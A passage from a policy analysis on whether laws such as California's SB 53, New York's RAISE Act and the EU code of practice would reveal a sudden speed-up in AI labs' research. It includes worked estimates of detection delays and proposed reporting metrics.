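Release reports come last, and the company decides when to publish them. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release one internal model that appeared stronger than its Mythos models. If only release triggered disclosure, the public would hear least about the models a company considered too dangerous to sell. A release report can also be out of date when it is published. For example, Infobae notes that Anthropic's October estimate of 1.7x left out newer unreleased models.

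A fixed reporting schedule limits how long a company can stay silent. Reports that show no change are still useful, because a year of them gives everyone an agreed baseline for judging the first unusual one. But a company that would rather not report a striking result in March can wait until after the cut-off date to run the test. Asking companies when each model finished training would make such delays easier to spot.

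Incident reports reveal little about the pace of progress, because fast research isn't an incident if it goes smoothly. They can still expose an ability outsiders didn't know about. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed what OpenAI's agents could do in a real network, but nobody could have told from it how quickly the agents had learned to do it.

Thresholds can be the fastest trigger if someone can tell when a model crosses them. A limit on training compute is easy to check, but it misses jumps that come from better algorithms. A limit on the pace of progress would catch those jumps, but it requires judgement. METR thought that Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but Anthropic told investors only in November that it had met the threshold. If the legal deadline starts when the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold,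 difficulty deciding can delay the report by months. Starting the deadline when the company can no longer rule out a crossing would avoid much of this delay but cause more false alarms.

### California's law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses three of the four triggers. According to *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

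SB 53 requires every developer of frontier models, large or small, to publish a report on each new model it releases, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the role of outside evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that companies which already publish this information in system cards comply automatically. This part of SB 53 therefore mostly makes an existing practice compulsory, and it does not require companies to disclose anything about models they keep in-house.

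Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish the safety framework and send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These summaries are due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

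The internal-use summary is the most promising of these duties for detecting an early jump, because it covers models that no outsider can test. But its wording leaves large gaps. It covers "any assessment", so a company that has not assessed a new model has nothing to summarise. It also concerns catastrophic risk, and a company might reasonably conclude that a model which doubles its research speed has not yet made a catastrophe much more likely. That was roughly Anthropic's position in August. A summary could therefore give the risk as "low" without mentioning the doubling.

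The public would not see the internal-use summaries, because California's *SB 53* provides for their confidential submission and exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly report on safety incidents, but it doesn't have to cover these summaries. State officials could therefore know about a capability jump for years without having to disclose it.

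SB 53 does not require a company to report how fast its models are improving or how much of its research is done by AI. The law covers pace mainly when a company's published framework includes a threshold for it. Anthropic's framework sets that threshold at a factor of 2, while Google DeepMind's gives no number, so the same legal duty produces a checkable statement from Anthropic but a vague one from Google DeepMind.

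### New York, Illinois and two California bills on auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The shorter deadline helps in an emergency, but the act doesn't require developers to report on the pace of capability progress.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028, but it also does not appear to require a measure of the pace of progress. Audits could still help indirectly, because an auditor checking whether Anthropic follows its own policy would have to ask how the company concluded that progress had "not yet" doubled. But audits usually cover a period that has ended, so they are better for correcting old statements than for giving early warning.

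Two other California proposals concern auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers with a certificate some protection in court. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither proposal would require companies to report how fast their research is moving or how much of it is automated. If another law required such reports, better auditors would make them more credible.

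### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report directly to regulators. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most powerful models can comply. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign send the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and then a report on each model when it goes on the market. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

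The code addresses the pace of progress more directly than the American laws do. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess risk. It also calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. If a company moved that estimate from 2029 to 2027, regulators would learn that it expected faster progress, even if it gave no reason.

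But a tier can cover a wide range of abilities, and a forecast is useful only if the company is willing to update it. The code doesn't require companies to report a measured rate of progress or the share of their research that AI does. The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A developer could argue that a model it uses only for its own research in California falls outside the act until it becomes part of a product.

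### The FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with colleagues from both parties, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Including companies that have only started training lets the government identify a developer before its model is finished. But once a company is above that threshold, this test can't detect its next capability jump, even if better algorithms double its pace of progress.

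Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's duties as model cards, risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, says the audits would be annual and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither account mentions a duty to report the pace of research or how far AI has automated it. The ongoing assessments might cover this, depending on how regulators defined them.

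Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. It would matter a good deal whether those rules keep a quarterly summary of internal use, since an annual audit can arrive a year after a capability jump. In September the bill was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

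A separate House bill, introduced on 25 June, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This requirement resembles a threshold trigger, and it would reveal a faster pace only if "dangerous" included the ability to speed up AI research.

| Rule | Main reports | Must companies report the pace or automation of research? |
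|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Before release; about every three months on internal use; incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's; incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | Apparently not |
| EU code of practice | At release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | No, but forecasts of the next risk tier |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (proposals) | Certification of models; register of auditors | No |
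| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Model cards, annual audits, incidents, ongoing assessments | Not among the duties its summaries describe |

### How long a jump can stay hidden

A simple calculation shows what the triggers are worth in months. A developer's models have been improving by 15 index points a year, and the pace suddenly doubles to 30. The excess over the old trend grows by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. Individual models scatter around the trend, so an analyst waits until the excess reaches 4 points before concluding that something has changed. With access to internal scores, that takes

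4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 months.

If the company releases each model three months after finishing it, outsiders who test public models see the same excess after 6.2 months. If they depend on a quarterly report that covers only released models, they may just have missed one and have to wait almost three months more:

3.2 + 3 + 3 = 9.2 months.

By then the developer is 11.5 points above its old trend, which is as much as it used to gain in nine months.

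| Source of information | Months until the change is visible |
|---|---|
| Internal scores as they arrive | 3.2 |
| Threshold report, due 15 days after the excess reaches 4 points | 3.7 |
| Quarterly report that includes internal models | 3.2 to 6.2 |
| Public models | 6.2 |
| Quarterly report on released models only | 6.2 to 9.2 |

Adding internal models to the quarterly report brings disclosure forward by three months. Making the report monthly instead brings it forward by at most two months and requires three times as many reports. A lawmaker who can win only one of these changes should therefore probably choose to add internal models.

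The delay also depends on how large the change is. If the pace rises by half, from 15 points a year to 22.5, the excess over the old trend grows by only 0.625 points a month and takes 6.4 months to reach 4 points, even with internal scores. The slowest route then takes more than a year.

An analyst can shorten the wait by accepting weaker evidence. If individual models' scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model has about a 2% chance of landing at least 4 points above the trend by luck, and a 16% chance of landing at least 2 points above it. Lowering the threshold to 2 points would cut the wait from 3.2 months to 1.6. Announcing an acceleration on that evidence would be reckless, but a regulator could use it as a reason to question the company in private.

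### The real delay at Anthropic

METR dated the change of pace at Anthropic to October 2025 and published its finding in November 2026, about 13 months later. That delay is longer than any in the example, but companies' secrecy explains only part of it.

Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the company's own index. At 1.9 times that rate, scores would rise above the old trend by about one more point each month, and the gap would reach 4 points in February 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, close to the roughly 6 points expected at the faster rate. The public therefore had the first clear sign after six months, much as the example suggests for models that companies disclose a few months after finishing them.

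Analysts argued for the next seven months over whether this was a single jump or a lasting change. Scores from three internal models that finished training between July and October helped settle the question. If companies had been required to file each model's score within 15 days of training, a regulator would have had the first of these scores by mid-August and the last by about mid-November. Better disclosure could have brought the conclusion forward by perhaps two or three months, but nobody could have confirmed a lasting change in the spring, because these models did not exist yet.

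The October 2025 date also depends on hindsight. An analyst working in January 2026 would have had to notice the bend without knowing that later models would stay on the steeper line, so a law that only required companies to announce an acceleration would work badly. If companies had to file dated scores for every model, whether or not they thought anything had changed, analysts could reconsider the date as new results came in.

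### What companies could report

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They suggest using several together because no single metric is reliable. The six below seem the most useful for noticing a change in pace.

| Metric | What it would catch | How it could mislead | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
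| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Faster progress in algorithms and data | The company picks tests that suit it | The public, at least as an industry average |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing experiments to directing and checking agents | Software can't record thinking away from the screen | The public, in broad categories |
| How compute is divided between uses | Growing use of AI inside the company | The company labels agents' work as "experiments" | Government, in confidence |
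| Compute's share of research spending | Spending moving from people to machines | One large training run has the same effect | Government, in confidence |
| AI's role in major decisions | AI starting to choose research directions | Staff play down how much they relied on it | Government, in confidence |
| What AI may do without approval | Companies trusting agents with larger steps | Practice differs from the written rules | A summary for the public, details in confidence |

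Chan and colleagues say the three metrics marked for government are good candidates for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals for the public. They consider the division of compute highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They rate AI's role in major decisions as similarly sensitive because it could expose strategy. The other three metrics are less sensitive, at least in summary form.

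The compute needed for a fixed score is the closest of the six to a measure of progress, but Chan and colleagues express it as a yearly percentage reduction, which can make an acceleration look small. A company that halves the compute it needs each year reports a 50% reduction. At twice that pace, it halves the compute twice and reports 75%, and at four times the pace it reports about 94%. A reader who saw 75% become 94% might not realise that the pace had doubled again. Reporting the number of halvings per year (1, 2 and 4) would make the acceleration clear.

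How a company divides its compute between customers and itself is informative because growth should increase both uses roughly in proportion. Suppose customers' use rises from 20 units to 30 while use by the company's own agents rises from 5 to 15. The ratio of agents' use to customers' use doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, which growth alone would not explain. A company could hide the change by counting its agents' work as part of the experiments they run. Other metrics would make this harder, since researchers' timesheets would still show them spending their days supervising agents.

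The list of what AI may do without approval could give the earliest warning, because a company usually has to permit something before it becomes common. If the list allows agents to launch small training runs in March and large ones in June, a regulator learns where the company expects to trust them next. Actual practice can be looser or stricter than the formal rules, though. For example, requiring approval provides little oversight if a tired researcher approves 200 requests a day without checking them.

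Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened. They also warn that automating the last task that holds research back could greatly speed up progress while barely changing those metrics. By Amdahl's formula, if AI does 95% of the work 20 times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole becomes about 10 times as fast. If AI then takes over the last 5% with the same speedup, the automated share rises by only five percentage points, but the pace of research roughly doubles, to 20 times the original.

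Measures of automation therefore can't replace scores for the models themselves. A useful filing would also list every model above a certain size, including unreleased ones, with its capability score and the date its training ended. That list would make the detection calculation possible, and the metrics of Chan and colleagues would then help explain any change in the scores.

### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory tracking

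In its September post, OpenAI wrote that "we and other companies should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI." It had made the same proposal in an earlier policy blueprint, and said it would keep publishing such information even without a law. The proposal goes further than the laws and bills above because it concerns RSI directly and would inform the public as well as regulators.

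The post doesn't specify which measures a company would have to use, how often it would report, who would check the figures or whether unreleased models would count. OpenAI also says it has to balance its own transparency against security and proprietary information. A law with an equally broad exception could let each company choose which figures to publish.

The choice of measures would matter a great deal. If a law had required OpenAI to report agents' working time in 2026, the resulting chart would have looked very alarming, while a chart of capability scores would have looked fairly calm.

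OpenAI may gain from such a law. It already publishes more than its rivals in some areas, and a legal duty would make them share the disadvantages of openness. It has also supported mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's potential gain doesn't make the proposal a bad one, because a rule that applies to everyone would remove one of the better excuses for secrecy, that a company publishing alone helps competitors who give nothing in return.

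OpenAI's post also shows that fast reporting is practical. It appeared on 6 September and included figures on agent use from mid-August, about three weeks earlier. A law that allowed a month for each report would not require anything unusual.

### Would disclosure help rivals?

Anthropic redacted METR's report partly because the details might help rivals go faster. That reason hardly applies to a capability score, since a competitor can't work out from it how to build the model.

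Disclosing even a bare number could affect the race, because a company that learns its rival has doubled its pace may cut its own safety testing to keep up. But researchers move between these companies and talk to each other, so competitors probably already know roughly how fast their rivals are moving. If so, secrecy would mostly keep the information from the public and governments.

Confidential filing would address much of the concern that disclosure helps competitors, and California already uses it for summaries about labs' internal use of their models. A regulator could keep the exact speedup figures private and publish broad ranges, such as "below 1.5x", "1.5x to 2.5x" and "above 2.5x". This would show the public whether progress had sped up substantially, while revealing little else to competitors.

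Industry-wide aggregates protect companies better than individual scores do, but they can hide a single company pulling ahead, which is the change people want to see. They are better at detecting a general acceleration. Suppose five developers each improve by 15 points a year and one of them doubles its pace. The average yearly improvement rises only from 15 points to 18, an extra 0.25 points a month. An average of five is less noisy, so an extra 1.8 points or so would stand out as clearly as 4 points did for one company (4 ÷ √5). Reaching that would still take about seven months, compared with three for the company's own scores. If all five doubled their pace together, the average would show it in about six weeks.

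When only a few companies report, aggregate figures protect their privacy less than they seem to. Each company can subtract its own figure from the total and work out the average of the others. If there are only two, each learns the other's exact figure.

### Security

A government office that collected several developers' internal scores, compute budgets and lists of what their agents are allowed to do would be an attractive target for spies. Regulators can reduce the damage from a theft by collecting less. A model's score and the date its training ended help regulators detect a jump but are nearly useless for building a model. The supporting records could stay at the company, where inspectors could examine them if a figure looked odd.

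### Distorted figures

Once a number has legal consequences, companies have a reason to influence it. Chan and colleagues expect that some might understate automation for fear of government intervention. If regulators responded to a high score on one index, a company could test a strong model with weak supporting software and report an accurate but misleading score.

Independent retesting is the obvious remedy. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties corroborate the companies' figures, or that outside organisations collect the data by a standard method. A regulator wouldn't have to retest every filing. If it picks one in five at random, a company that shades its figures in every quarterly report has about a 59% chance of facing at least one check within a year (1 − 0.8⁴). Employees would help too, since SB 53 already protects whistleblowers and a false figure in a compulsory report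 would give them something specific to report.

*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critical commentary on a proposed federal framework, objects that recursive self-improvement has no agreed evaluation method. The framework would leave a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to develop one later with the companies it measures. The commentary compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which after four years still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

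This is a good reason not to write "report when you reach RSI" into a law, but a weaker reason not to collect dated scores and compute figures, which companies can file without anyone agreeing on what RSI means. Regulators could start with imperfect measures and keep them stable, so that even a biased series would show a change. When a better method appeared, companies could report by both methods for a year so that analysts could join the old series to the new one.

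### The burden of reporting

Companies already have much of the data. Chan and colleagues note that developers probably track their compute in detail to control costs, and record their research spending for budgets and taxes. If each quarterly filing took ten people a week, the total would be 40 weeks of work a year, which is less than one full-time job and trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Software to record how researchers spend their time would cost more and raise privacy concerns, so lawmakers could reasonably wait to require it.

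The government may have the greater burden. California's internal-use summaries go to an office whose main work is preparing for emergencies. That office would need someone who could read a table of model scores, notice that the latest two were above the trend and call the company the same week. Without such a person, a quarterly filing could sit unread for months, and the office would learn of a jump no sooner than if it had waited for the next release.
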